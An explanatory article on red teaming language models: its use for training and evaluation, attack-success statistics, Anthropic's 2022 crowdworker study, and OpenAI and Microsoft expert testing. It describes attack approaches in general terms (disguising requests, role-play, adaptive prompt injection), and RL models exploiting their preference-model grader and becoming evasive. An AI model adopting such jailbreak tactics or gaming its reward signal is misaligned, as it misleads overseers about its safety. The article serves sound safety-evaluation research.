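# Red Teaming for Model Alignment and for Model Evaluation, and Why Human Testers Are Hard to Scale

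## What red teaming is for: improving a model and measuring it

In artificial intelligence, red teaming means searching for inputs that make a model behave badly. The model is usually generative, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, which writes text in response to an input called a prompt. The red team, which may be people, programs or both, tries to get the model to do something its developers trained it to avoid, such as explaining how to build a weapon. Developers train the model on the resulting failures so that it stops failing in the same way, and they count the failures to measure how safe the model is.

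The term "red team" dates from the Cold War. In the early 1960s the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, ran simulations for the US military in which a red team represented the Soviet Union and a blue team the United States. People in computer security later adopted the term for people hired to break into an organisation's systems and report how they got in. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) traces the idea itself back hundreds of years, to warfare and religion.

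Red teaming is new to AI. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of research on making AI systems act as people intend, traces the practice to two studies from 2022. In one, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had 324 crowdworkers attack its language models. In the other, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed using one language model to test another. Definitions are still loose. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) defines red teaming as a structured exploration of a new system's risks, which would cover almost any careful testing. *STAR* (2024) adds adversarial intent, meaning that a red teamer deliberately tries to cause bad behaviour that an ordinary user may come across by accident. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) finds no consensus on scope, structure or how to assess an exercise. Asking what a given exercise is for clears up some of the confusion.

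### The steps that both purposes share

Whatever the purpose, the team starts by choosing a harm to look for. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) treats this choice as part of a threat model, a description of the system, its possible weaknesses and the situations in which somebody might exploit them or come to harm. For example, the team might check whether the model will help with phishing, the use of fraudulent messages and websites to trick people into giving up their passwords.

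A tester then writes an adversarial prompt, an input meant to make the target model (the model under attack) fail. A plain request sometimes works, but more often the tester disguises it, for instance by setting it inside a story or translating it into another language. Because language models normally choose their words partly at random, the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and a usable phishing page on the next.

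Last, a judge decides whether the response counts as a failure. The judge can be a person, a classifier (a program trained to sort text into categories) or another language model. CSET examined 23 red-teaming resources and related evaluation tools. More than half of the evaluation tools came with AI judges, and none explicitly provided for scoring by people. Their documentation offered no guarantee that the AI judges were reliable.

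A vague choice of harm makes every later step unreliable. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a position paper from Microsoft, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) took the ten prompts about political activities from a well-known set of "harmful" prompts and checked them against OpenAI's usage policy. Only one would clearly break the policy if a model complied, seven were borderline, and two were plainly harmless, so a model that answered all ten would have looked far worse than it was.

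### Where the purposes part

The tester now has a prompt, a response and a verdict. Alignment training moves a model's behaviour towards what its developers intend. For this, the developer can pair the phishing prompt with a safe answer and train the model to give that answer, or turn the verdict into a penalty that steers the model away from such responses. Researchers call training on attacks adversarial training. In an evaluation, the model stays fixed. The developer counts the verdicts to produce a score, then compares it with an earlier version's score or considers it when deciding whether to release the model.

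A training set of attacks needs variety. A model trained on a thousand attacks that disguise a request in the same way may learn to refuse that disguise and still comply when the request is disguised differently. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) documents this problem for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a message or document that the model reads. Adversarial training remained brittle when its examples covered too few strategies. The attacks should also be close to the model's current weaknesses, because the model learns almost nothing from an attack it already refuses every time. An attack that works half the time exposes behaviour that training can change. These weaknesses change after each round of training, so a person or a program has to search for them again, which is a large part of why red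 teaming by hand gets expensive.

A few wrong verdicts among thousands do little damage here, because the correct ones outweigh them as long as the mistakes share no pattern. But a judge that passed every failure in one language would reinforce those failures in the model. Crowdworkers give the same response different scores, and *AI Alignment* describes the common remedy of asking them to pick the better of two answers instead of scoring each one.

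An evaluation is less forgiving, because errors in judging go straight into the result. Let α be the true share of responses that are failures. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of real failures that the judge catches, and FPR, the false positive rate, the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. The share of failures that the evaluation will report, on average, is then

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

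Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case where two models both fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, yet the evaluation reports failure rates of 60% for one model and 46% for the other. Their figures imply that the judge catches 90% of the first model's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless answers, compared with 76% and 16% for the second. A fair comparison therefore requires the judge to make each kind of mistake at the same rate on both models, not just to be equally accurate on both. Studies rarely check this.

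An evaluation also needs a defined set of attacks, so that everyone knows what the score refers to, and it must be repeatable. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) point out in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that the score can change between sessions even when the prompts stay the same, and they suggest averaging over successive runs. Free-form testing by people is even harder to repeat, because what gets tried varies from tester to tester and from day to day. OpenAI addresses this by turning the findings of its human campaigns into automated tests that it can rerun on later models.

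### Why one set of attacks cannot fully serve both

A developer who has paid for a good set of attacks will want to use it both to improve the model and to measure it. *AI Alignment* holds that these two objectives "aren't separable", since anyone who attacks a model to check it also produces material for training it. Testing does produce such material, but using the same attacks to both train and grade the model causes problems.

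Suppose a developer trains a model on 500 phishing prompts, tests it on the same 500, and finds that it refuses nearly all of them. The model may have learned not to help with phishing, or it may have learned only to recognise those prompts, and the score would be the same either way. Evaluators therefore test the model on held-out attacks, which developers keep out of training, to see whether its new robustness generalises.

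A set of attacks built for training also makes a poor test, even before any training has happened, because people keep only the attacks that worked. The model they attacked has therefore failed on every one, and almost any other model will do better simply because the attacks weren't chosen for their success against it. If the developer instead keeps replacing attacks to follow the model's changing weaknesses, this year's score and last year's come from different tests.

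An easy way to hold out attacks for testing is to shuffle one campaign's attacks and reserve a fifth of them, but if the testers relied on a few tricks, many of the reserved attacks will be near-copies of the training examples. A stricter test reserves whole families of attack. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends publishing the gap between a model's results on known and novel families. Kaur also recommends that independent bodies keep the held-out sets under controlled access, since any public set eventually loses its value as a test.

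Even unseen attacks underestimate how often a model will fail if they were fixed in advance. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed attacks with adaptive ones, which are revised based on how a particular defended model responds. Several defences with low failure rates under fixed attacks failed in up to 50% of cases under adaptive ones. The paper reports only the most successful attack of each type for each defence, so 50% is a worst case, but a determined attacker will look for the attack that works best.

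### Attack success rate and the number of tries

The usual score is the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks or test scenarios in which the judge finds a failure. If 30 of 200 phishing prompts succeed, the rate is 15%. The rate means little unless the reader knows how many tries each prompt had.

If a single try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

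1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p at 1% and k at 100, this comes to about 63%. A model that resists a given attack 99 times out of 100 will therefore probably fail at least once if someone repeats the attack 100 times.

Published comparisons have gone wrong on this point. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft discuss a study that credited one attack method with an 89% success rate and another with 31%, both against Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023. The first method had 392 responses per prompt in which to succeed, while the second had only one. With 392 tries, even an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The Microsoft team then tested a smaller Llama 2 model by sending it 160 undisguised prompts, 50 times each, with the randomness of its word choice set high. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response was judged a failure by the model.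 The best of 17 elaborate attack methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, under a slightly different judge, so much of the success credited to such methods may have come from repeated tries.

The formula assumes that p is the same for every prompt, but real prompts differ. Suppose that one prompt in a set of 100 always succeeds and the other 99 never do. The success rate is 1% on a single try and still 1% after 100 tries per prompt, whereas the formula predicts 63%. Real sets fall between this case and one where every prompt has the same p. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reviews experiments in which the success rate, averaged over many prompts, approached 100% along a power law, much more slowly than the formula predicts with a single p. An evaluator who wants the rate at 100 tries should measure it at 100 tries, or at least estimate p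 separately for each prompt.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach. Evaluation sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day, so the researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tried to forecast risk at larger scales. For n different queries with failure probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), and the few queries with the highest probabilities often account for most of it. The researchers measured these probabilities on a small sample and extrapolated to the worst queries in a much larger one. When they went from 900 queries to 90,000, their misuse forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time.

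### When the testers find nothing

If an evaluator runs n tests and sees no failures, the true failure rate may not be zero, but it is probably not large, and the rule of three gives an upper limit. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n when p is small. This is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. The rule is familiar in medicine, where, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it was first discussed in 1975 as a way to interpret drug trials in which nobody had a particular side effect.

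Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, applies it to AdvBench, a public set of 520 adversarial prompts. If a model fails on none of them, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. That result is useful for judging common failures but gives only weak reassurance about rare ones. A model that fails once in a thousand tries would still pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time. The evaluator would need about 3,000 prompts to bring that chance below 5%.

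All of this assumes that the tests are independent random draws from a population the evaluator can name. Benchmark prompts often aren't independent, because many are written from one template and related prompts tend to succeed or fail together. With 25 prompts to a template and a correlation of only 0.1 between them, 520 prompts give about as much information as 150 independent ones, by Kaur's correction. The population matters as much. Kaur found that prompts in two leading benchmarks resemble one another more than three times as closely as they resemble real users' messages, so finding no failures on them sets no limit on failures in ordinary use. The result may be more informative about deliberate attacks, but no large public sample of those exists for comparison. Results also depend on the model's settings. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck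 and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the same prompt to the same model produced no harmful responses at one level of randomness and four at a higher level.

A creative human tester breaks the assumption altogether, because she chooses each prompt by what she thinks will work and how the model responded to earlier ones, rather than at random. If she tries a hundred prompts and none work, the rule of three does not show that the model's failure rate is below 3%. Kaur counts such a session as one trial, and the exact upper bound after a single clean trial is 95%, which rules out almost nothing. Even that bound would apply to how often sessions like hers succeed, not how often users meet a failure. Likewise, if 20 of her hundred prompts work, that does not mean users would see the model fail 20% of the time, because she was looking for prompts that work.

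Finding a failure and estimating how often it happens are different tasks. To find a failure, the tester should be as clever and opportunistic as possible, and one reproducible success is enough to show that the model can fail that way. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their criticism because it isn't meant to measure anything. Estimating how often a failure happens requires sampling, which a good tester avoids when looking for failures.

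Sources differ on whether a skilled attacker's failure is evidence that a defence works. CSET compares red teaming to hiring people to break into a bank, and takes a vault that stays locked as evidence that the security works. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence against prompt injection, is stricter. It tested the defended model with an automated attack optimiser, which never received a signal it could use to improve its attacks. The paper does not report this as robustness, because a search can fail for reasons unrelated to the strength of the defence.

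The disagreement depends on how often the same attackers succeed against a model already known to be unsafe and how often they succeed against one that is acceptably safe, both of which can be measured. Suppose they break the unsafe model in 90% of campaigns and the safe one in 10%. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely if the new model is safe as if it is unsafe, so it is good evidence of safety. If they break the safe model in 85% of campaigns instead, the ratio drops to 1.5 and a failed campaign is very weak evidence. These rates are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements of any real red team. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build reference models with a known dangerous capability, but almost none of them publish how often their testers draw it out.

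## Anthropic's 2022 study: 324 crowdworkers, used for both purposes

Between November 2021 and June 2022, Anthropic paid 324 people in the United States to provoke its language models into bad behaviour. The company trained new models on the results, then had crowdworkers attack those models through the same interface to see whether the training had worked. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes the method and its problems in unusual detail. Anthropic also published all 38,961 attacks. The study is still useful, although the models are long obsolete and their failure rates matter little today. It shows what happens when one campaign has to supply both training data and a measurement, and it gives enough figures to calculate the labour cost.

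### What the workers did

Anthropic recruited 307 of the workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. It asked them to get an AI assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". Workers saw a short list of sample topics but could try anything, as long as they avoided obvious profanity and kept to one topic per conversation. Before starting, each worker wrote a short description of the planned attack. The software assigned models at random, and workers didn't know which one they were talking to.

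At each turn the assistant gave two responses, and the worker picked the more harmful one and continued the conversation from it. Showing two responses gave the worker two chances per turn to catch a failure, and each choice also gave Anthropic a comparison it could use in training. The researchers left workers to decide what counted as "harmful" because they considered the concept too complex and subjective to define.

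Most conversations lasted one to four turns, and five conversations made up one paid task. At the end of each conversation, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). A worker who stayed for four turns had seen eight responses, so a high rating is closer to success within eight tries than on a single try.

### From choices to a training signal

The comparisons trained a preference model, which is a language model that learns to predict which of two responses people will choose. It gives every response a score. If response A scores a and response B scores b, the predicted chance that people prefer A is

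1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The workers had picked the more harmful response, so the researchers trained the preference model to score the other one higher. A high score therefore means a harmless response.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes this training. The main dataset held about 42,000 red-teaming comparisons, excluding those in which the worker had only the slightest preference, and about 44,000 comparisons from ordinary conversations in which workers picked the more helpful response. The preference model learned from both kinds because a model that only had to avoid harm could do so by refusing everything.

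Anthropic used the scores to make models safer in two ways. One was rejection sampling, in which a model writes 16 responses, the preference model scores them, and the user sees only the best one (the workers saw the best two). This needs no further training of the model that writes the responses, but every reply takes more computation. The other was reinforcement learning (RL), which trains the model itself. The model answers many prompts, receives the preference model's score for each answer as a reward, and becomes more likely to write answers that score well. Training also included a small penalty for moving too far from the starting model, though Bai and colleagues suspect that it had little effect.

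For the evaluation, Ganguli and colleagues compared these two kinds of model with two that used no red-teaming data. The plain model had one sample conversation in its prompt, just enough to make it behave like an assistant. The prompted model had 14, which showed a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Each of the four kinds came in three sizes, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The workers attacked some of the twelve models far more often than others.

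| Parameters | Plain | Prompted | Rejection sampling | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 1,151 | 2,044 | 1,445 | 2,498 |
| 13 billion | 2,587 | 2,174 | 1,263 | 2,292 |
| 52 billion | 1,414 | 17,739 | 1,273 | 3,081 |

The largest prompted model received 17,739 attacks, or 46% of the total, because its conversations supplied the preference model's training data. The other eleven models together received the remaining 21,222.

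This arrangement avoids one problem with using the same attacks for both purposes. The workers wrote new attacks for the RL models and adapted them to the models' responses, so the models could not do well just by recognising prompts from training.

The two purposes still conflicted in the choice workers made at each turn. Picking the more harmful response pushed the conversation further towards harm, which helped testers explore how badly a model could behave but was a poor way to teach good behaviour. Bai and colleagues found that, after the first turn, their models were never exposed to sophisticated replies to harmful requests, such as one that explains the problem and tries to talk the person out of it. The models learned only what not to do, and the easiest way to avoid doing it is to refuse. Bai and colleagues recommend asking workers to pick the better response instead when collecting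 training data. Later that year, *Constitutional AI* (2022) went further, using human feedback only for helpfulness and AI feedback for harmlessness.

### What the workers' ratings and the scores showed

Ganguli and colleagues measured the success of each attack in two ways. They used the worker's own rating and the preference model's score for the most harmful reply in the conversation, which was the reply it scored lowest.

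On both measures, rejection sampling made models harder to attack, though the researchers thought these models were often harmless only because they were evasive. The 14 sample conversations made little or no difference on either measure. This surprised the researchers, because the same technique had reduced toxic output in their earlier tests with fixed prompts. They suggest that fixed prompts may be less adversarial than a person who keeps trying.

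The two measures gave different results on model size. By the preference model's score, RL models became harder to attack as they grew, and the largest did as well as rejection sampling. The other three kinds showed no such trend. By the workers' ratings, no kind of model showed a clear trend with size. The paper's abstract reports the trend for RL models but doesn't mention that it appears on only one of the two measures. A memo with the same title, Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, repeats the finding for a wider audience and charts only the preference model's score.

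### Grading a model with its own training signal

The RL models were trained to raise that score, which makes it a less reliable measure of their safety. Suppose a preference model gives high scores to any reply that recommends a therapist. Training will push the RL model to recommend therapists, and its score will rise whether or not a person would call the replies safer. Something like this happened at Anthropic. Bai and colleagues report that many of their earlier RL models gave the same exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive, for example by suggesting professional help whenever a user expressed displeasure.

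Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote, saying they expected RL models to do well on this measure by design. Rejection sampling has the same weakness because it picks responses by the same score. The workers' ratings independently support the result for rejection sampling, but nothing comparable supports the size trend for RL.

The trend could come from how the researchers paired their models. They trained each RL model with a preference model of its own size. If the largest preference model then graded all the conversations, the largest RL model would have an advantage unrelated to safety, because it had trained against its own grader while the smaller ones had trained against weaker versions of it.

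Bai and colleagues tried to measure how much a model can gain by exploiting the preference model that scores it. They split their comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, trained a model by RL against one, and scored it with both. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the preference model used in training gave higher scores than the other. The gap probably understates the problem, because both preference models were trained on data from the same pool of workers and could share the same errors. The RL model's scores on red-teaming prompts were also near the top of the range in the preference model's training data, where there were few examples.

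When crowdworkers compared models directly, however, they found those trained on both kinds of data much less harmful than those trained only to be helpful. So there is fairly good evidence that red-teaming data made Anthropic's models safer, but only weak evidence that it worked better on larger models.

The obvious remedy is to grade with something that played no part in training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns readers never to evaluate such a system only with the reward model that trained it. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, used two AI evaluators and always graded a trained model with the evaluator that hadn't supplied that model's training data.

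A second AI judge helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) found that two judges' mistakes overlapped a lot. Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful, confidently rated 30 of the 267 harmful responses in a test set as safe. Llama-Guard-3, Meta's safety classifier, confidently rated 15 of the same 30 as safe, compared with about three expected if the judges' errors were independent.

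Lee and colleagues then used Jev's probabilities as the reward in RL and measured the results with separate judges. According to their main reference judge, the amount of harm that Jev confidently passed fell in all 11 training runs, and clearly in seven. In most runs, though, it fell more slowly than the harm that Jev detected, so it made up a growing share of the remaining harm. The researchers also had people label a sample of late responses. Jev had confidently passed ten that people judged harmful, and no AI judge caught more than one of them. Using a different judge for evaluation is still better than reusing the training signal, but people have to do some of the checking.

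### What the labour cost

Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 per attack. At that rate, 38,961 attacks cost between about $58,000 and $74,000. This figure is approximate because the Upwork testers earned $20 an hour, but it agrees with the paper's estimate of at least $60,000 for the crowdworkers. Workers could finish at least two sets, or ten attacks, an hour, so the whole campaign would have taken no more than about 3,900 hours, roughly two years of full-time work for one person.

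Wages were a small part of the study's cost. Ganguli and colleagues estimate that engineering time and computing raised the cost at least tenfold, to $600,000 or more. If so, a program that wrote every attack for free would have saved Anthropic at most about a tenth of the total. The savings matter more when a developer has to repeat the exercise.

After the campaign, Anthropic hired Upwork freelancers at $20 an hour or more to review a sample of 1,000 attack conversations, with three people reading each one. Covering the whole dataset this way would have taken about 117,000 readings. To protect the reviewers, Anthropic built a preview that let them skip upsetting conversations, kept in daily contact with them and surveyed their mood. They mostly reported enjoying the work.

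Evaluations cost more when failures are rare. Across the study, workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful. Estimating a rate like that to within five percentage points takes about 350 independent attacks, which would cost $525 to $665 at Anthropic's rates. By the rule of three, concluding that the true rate is probably below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 attacks without a single success, which would cost $4,500 to $5,700.

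That pays for one harm and one version of one model. Anthropic's reviewers sorted conversations under 20 topic tags. Testing a model on 20 harms at this standard would take 60,000 attacks, up to 6,000 hours (a full-time week for 150 people), and $90,000 to $114,000 in wages, which is more than the workers earned in the entire 2022 study. In the last phase of the work that Bai and colleagues describe, Anthropic updated its models roughly every week for about five weeks. Repeating the full test for each update would have cost around half a million dollars in total.

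Training data gets more expensive in the same way as a model gets safer, because the developer pays human testers for every attack but learns mainly from the ones that work. When 35% of attacks succeed, each success costs $4 to $5. If only one in a thousand succeeds, each success costs $1,500 to $1,900.

Sharing a dataset of attacks spreads the cost of collecting them. Ganguli and colleagues gave this cost as one reason to publish theirs, and Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations* later reported hundreds of thousands of free downloads of one of the company's red-teaming datasets. But a shared dataset goes out of date, both as training data and as a test.

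### Problems that a bigger budget would not have solved

The calculation above treats every attack as an independent draw, but the 2022 attacks were far from independent. About 50 workers wrote 80% of them, roughly 620 each, and people who write that many attacks tend to reuse what works. If attacks by the same worker had a correlation of only 0.1, the correction that Kaur applies to related benchmark prompts would reduce these workers' roughly 31,000 attacks to the equivalent of about 500 independent ones. The 0.1 is an assumption for illustration, but it shows how little an extra thousand attacks from the same person may add.

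The reliance on a few people mostly limits the range of failures the campaign could find. It has less effect on the comparison between models, because the software assigned models at random and so a prolific worker's habits affected all of them. Ganguli and colleagues also reran their analysis with statistical controls for each worker's skill, the harmfulness of the planned attack and the recruitment platform, and their main results held up.

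Piece rates made the repetition worse. Some workers wrote a template that asked for an insult beginning with a given letter about a given group, then changed the letter and the group to produce more attacks, which makes sense for anyone paid by the conversation. Specialists in content moderation had advised Anthropic to pay for time instead of quotas, out of concern for workers' stress. Anthropic did so for the reviewers, but the Mechanical Turk workers who wrote most of the attacks stayed on piece rates. Bai and colleagues found it easier to get very high-quality conversations from people on hourly pay, while Mechanical Turk produced data much faster. Better incentives would probably raise the cost of each attack above $1.90.

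#### Disagreement about what counts as success

The reviewers who read the 1,000 sampled conversations also rated each attack's success, on the same scale from 0 to 4 that the attackers had used. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by luck. Let P be the share of pairs of ratings that match, and C the share that would match if everyone rated at random while using each rating as often as they really did. Then

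kappa = (P − C) / (1 − C).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Kappa was 0.32 across the three reviewers and the original attacker. Part of the disagreement is trivial, because a 3 and a 4 count as a complete mismatch, just like a 0 and a 4. When the researchers reduced the scale to success (3 or 4) and failure (anything lower), kappa rose to 0.49. Leaving out the attacker raised it to 0.55, the highest value they found.

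Suppose reviewers call 35% of attacks successful. Two people rating at random at that rate would both say "success" 12% of the time and both say "failure" 42% of the time, so they would agree on about 55% of attacks by chance. A kappa of 0.55, the figure from the most favourable comparison, would then mean that two reviewers agree on about 80% of attacks and disagree on about one in five.

People still often disagreed when asked to choose between two responses, a common remedy for inconsistent scoring. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers picked the same response only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They suspect the sample was unusually difficult but still call the agreement poor.

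Hiring more raters would average out carelessness, but it would not settle what people mean by harm, and neither do automated judges. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight automated evaluators on the same 1,040 responses, half from Llama 2 and half from its successor, Llama 3. One of the researchers labelled every response by hand and found similar attack success rates for the two models, 4.2% and 5.0%. One evaluator's rates were 4.4% and 1.9%, which makes Llama 2 look weaker, while another's were 3.5% and 7.7%, which makes Llama 3 look weaker. Some of the differences came from errors, such as flagging a refusal because it mentioned bombs, and others from different ideas of harm. Some evaluators counted any response that wasn't a refusal, while others required one that could plausibly hurt somebody.

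In the 2022 study, the preference model's score is circular for the models that matter most, and people often disagree on the ratings that could be used instead. Random disagreement would mostly average out over a thousand or more conversations per model, so it probably doesn't explain why the workers' ratings show no trend with model size. A difference in standards could explain it, because workers may have rated whether they got what they were after rather than how harmful the worst reply was.

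#### What the crowd could not judge or did not try

Some attacks needed expertise to assess. Workers asked for instructions for making bombs and methamphetamine, and Ganguli and colleagues couldn't know whether those workers could tell a working recipe from nonsense. Wan and colleagues had the same difficulty with more ordinary material. An annotator who can program can judge whether code would work, but may find an invented claim about an unfamiliar country plausible. Adding crowdworkers wouldn't help if none of them know the subject. Ganguli and colleagues suggest bringing in specialist organisations, and Anthropic's *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety* later described the company's move from crowdworkers to testing for national-security risks.

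The crowdworkers also never tried some kinds of attack. Anthropic had trained its models partly on computer code, yet Ganguli and colleagues found no attempts to make them write malicious programs. Because nobody tested for this, the lack of recorded failures is not evidence of safety, whatever statistical rule is applied. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, got harmful output from an RL model by asking it to play a malevolent character, an attack that is also missing from the published dataset. The open instructions may have contributed to these gaps. Ganguli and colleagues could have told workers that attacks involving code were welcome, but they worried that more guidance would reduce creativity and were unsure how much to give.

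Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* later listed crowdsourcing alongside expert testers and automated attacks. According to Fortune's *Anthropic calls for AI red teaming to be standardized* (2024), the company regards crowdsourced and other open-ended testing as offering more breadth than depth. The 2022 results suggest that this breadth is also limited, because crowdworkers who receive the same instructions and pay tend to try similar attacks. They may also miss failures that occur without an attack, since someone whose job is to provoke the model has little reason to try a harmless question. Researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic have since used an automated search to find innocuous requests that lead models to misbehave, including some that drew enthusiastic recommendations for illegal contraband.

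## Expert testers at OpenAI and Microsoft: where the labour goes

OpenAI and Microsoft use specialists to judge answers that crowdworkers can't, such as instructions for a weapon. OpenAI has asked outside experts to test its leading models since 2022, when it released the image generator DALL·E 2. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company chooses these experts and what it does with their findings. Microsoft relies mainly on an in-house team, whose members published an account of their work in 2025. Neither account gives the hours or cost of a campaign, but together they show which parts of the work are hard to scale.

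### How OpenAI runs a campaign

OpenAI's staff set the first priorities because they have seen the early test results. For each area, they ask what could go wrong, who would suffer and who or what would cause it, then recruit suitable testers. For the language model GPT-4, they prioritised natural science, cybersecurity and signs that the model might act on its own or seek power. For DALL·E 3, a later image generator, they were more concerned about misleading pictures and stereotypes, which call for different testers. They also consider testers' age, gender, location, education and languages. Once the experts start work, they can add areas or make the existing ones more specific.

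The company also has to decide which version of the model to give testers. An early version without safeguards can reveal what the model is capable of while there is still time to act, but it differs from the eventual product, so some findings will be obsolete by release. A version with safeguards is closer to what users will get. Testers can examine the complete product, including monitoring and the enforcement of usage rules, only after it has been released to the public.

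Experts looking for new risks often get open-ended instructions. In more structured tests, OpenAI decides in advance which areas to test, which attackers to imagine and how to format the report. Some testers use an API that lets them send many prompts automatically, while others use the consumer product or a platform that shows several responses side by side.

For each finding, a tester usually records the prompt and response, the type of harm, a risk rating and the reasons for it. OpenAI's staff then work out whether an existing policy covers the case and whether the response breaks it. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave. Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice when it replied. A fixed set of tests would have missed this unless someone had thought to check for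 it. OpenAI responded with safeguards and a test that detects when the model departs from its approved voices.

Tests like this let the company reuse what its paid testers found. For DALL·E 3, testers found ways to get sexual images, pictures of self-harm and images suited to misinformation. GPT-4 then wrote more prompts like theirs, and a classifier built on GPT-4 checked whether the system refused each request or safely rewrote it before making a picture. Because GPT-4 was used for both steps, a harm it didn't recognise could be missing from the prompts and also go unnoticed in the grading.

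The campaigns mainly serve evaluation, though they also help improve the model, since early findings can inform later rounds of training.

Ahmad and colleagues list six limits:

- Findings can go out of date as the model changes.
- Campaigns take a lot of time and money, which smaller organisations may not have.
- The work can harm testers psychologically.
- Details of a new attack can help people misuse the model.
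- Testers with research or business interests gain an unfair advantage from early access.
- As models improve, people need more knowledge to judge their answers and more effort to make them fail.

OpenAI's public summary of the paper lists only three of these, leaving out cost, harm to testers and the advantage of early access.

### Microsoft's growing workload

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team carried out more than 80 operations, covering over 100 products, between 2021 and October 2024. The team looks for failures and leaves the repairs to the product teams. Because it tests whole products, some of its findings have little to do with AI. For example, one video-processing application used an outdated piece of ordinary software through which an attacker could reach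 internal systems. The testers also play users with no bad intentions, including people in distress, because a harmful answer is probably worse when the user wasn't trying to provoke it.

Microsoft was soon releasing too many AI products for its red team to test entirely by hand, so it built PyRIT, an open-source toolkit that supplies prompts, rewrites them, runs attacks and scores the responses. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) records more than 100 red-team operations in 2025, about five times the earlier yearly average, and nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026. A review is different from a red-team operation, and one operation can cover several products, but the gap between the two figures suggests that the team attacks only a fraction of what Microsoft releases.

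In July 2026 Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA). According to its *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, finding many of the most serious failures requires technical, linguistic or regional knowledge that no single internal team can fully match. One part of the alliance funds 18 university labs on six continents. *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026) reports a $25,000 gift to a University of Washington lab, and NYU (2026) reports the same amount for one of its research groups. If all 18 labs received that much, the total would be $450,000.

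These gifts don't directly fund testing, because the labs choose their own research. Microsoft is building a network of specialists it can bring in when testing requires expertise in particular attacks, languages or technical fields. The announcement doesn't give the network's size or how Microsoft will pay its members.

### Causes that more money would relieve

Testing in more languages multiplies the work, so a developer testing for 20 harms in ten languages has 200 combinations to cover. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, note that most red-teaming datasets use English prompts and come overwhelmingly from institutions in the Global North, broadly the world's richer countries. They also interviewed 22 people who build or evaluate such datasets and found that, when thinking about risk, these practitioners tended to overlook who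 uses the model and in what setting.

Some safety training carries over between languages. Microsoft's team tested its Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The developers had used only English in the final stage of training, which includes safety, yet the models' refusals and resistance to attack held up surprisingly well in the other three languages. All four languages have plenty of written text for a model to learn from, though, and Bullwinkel and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for languages with less. Testing in other languages also takes more than translating English prompts, because what counts as harmful varies with local politics and culture. For most languages, a developer with enough money could hire people who know both the language and the place, but it would still have to decide whose standards to apply when those people disagree.

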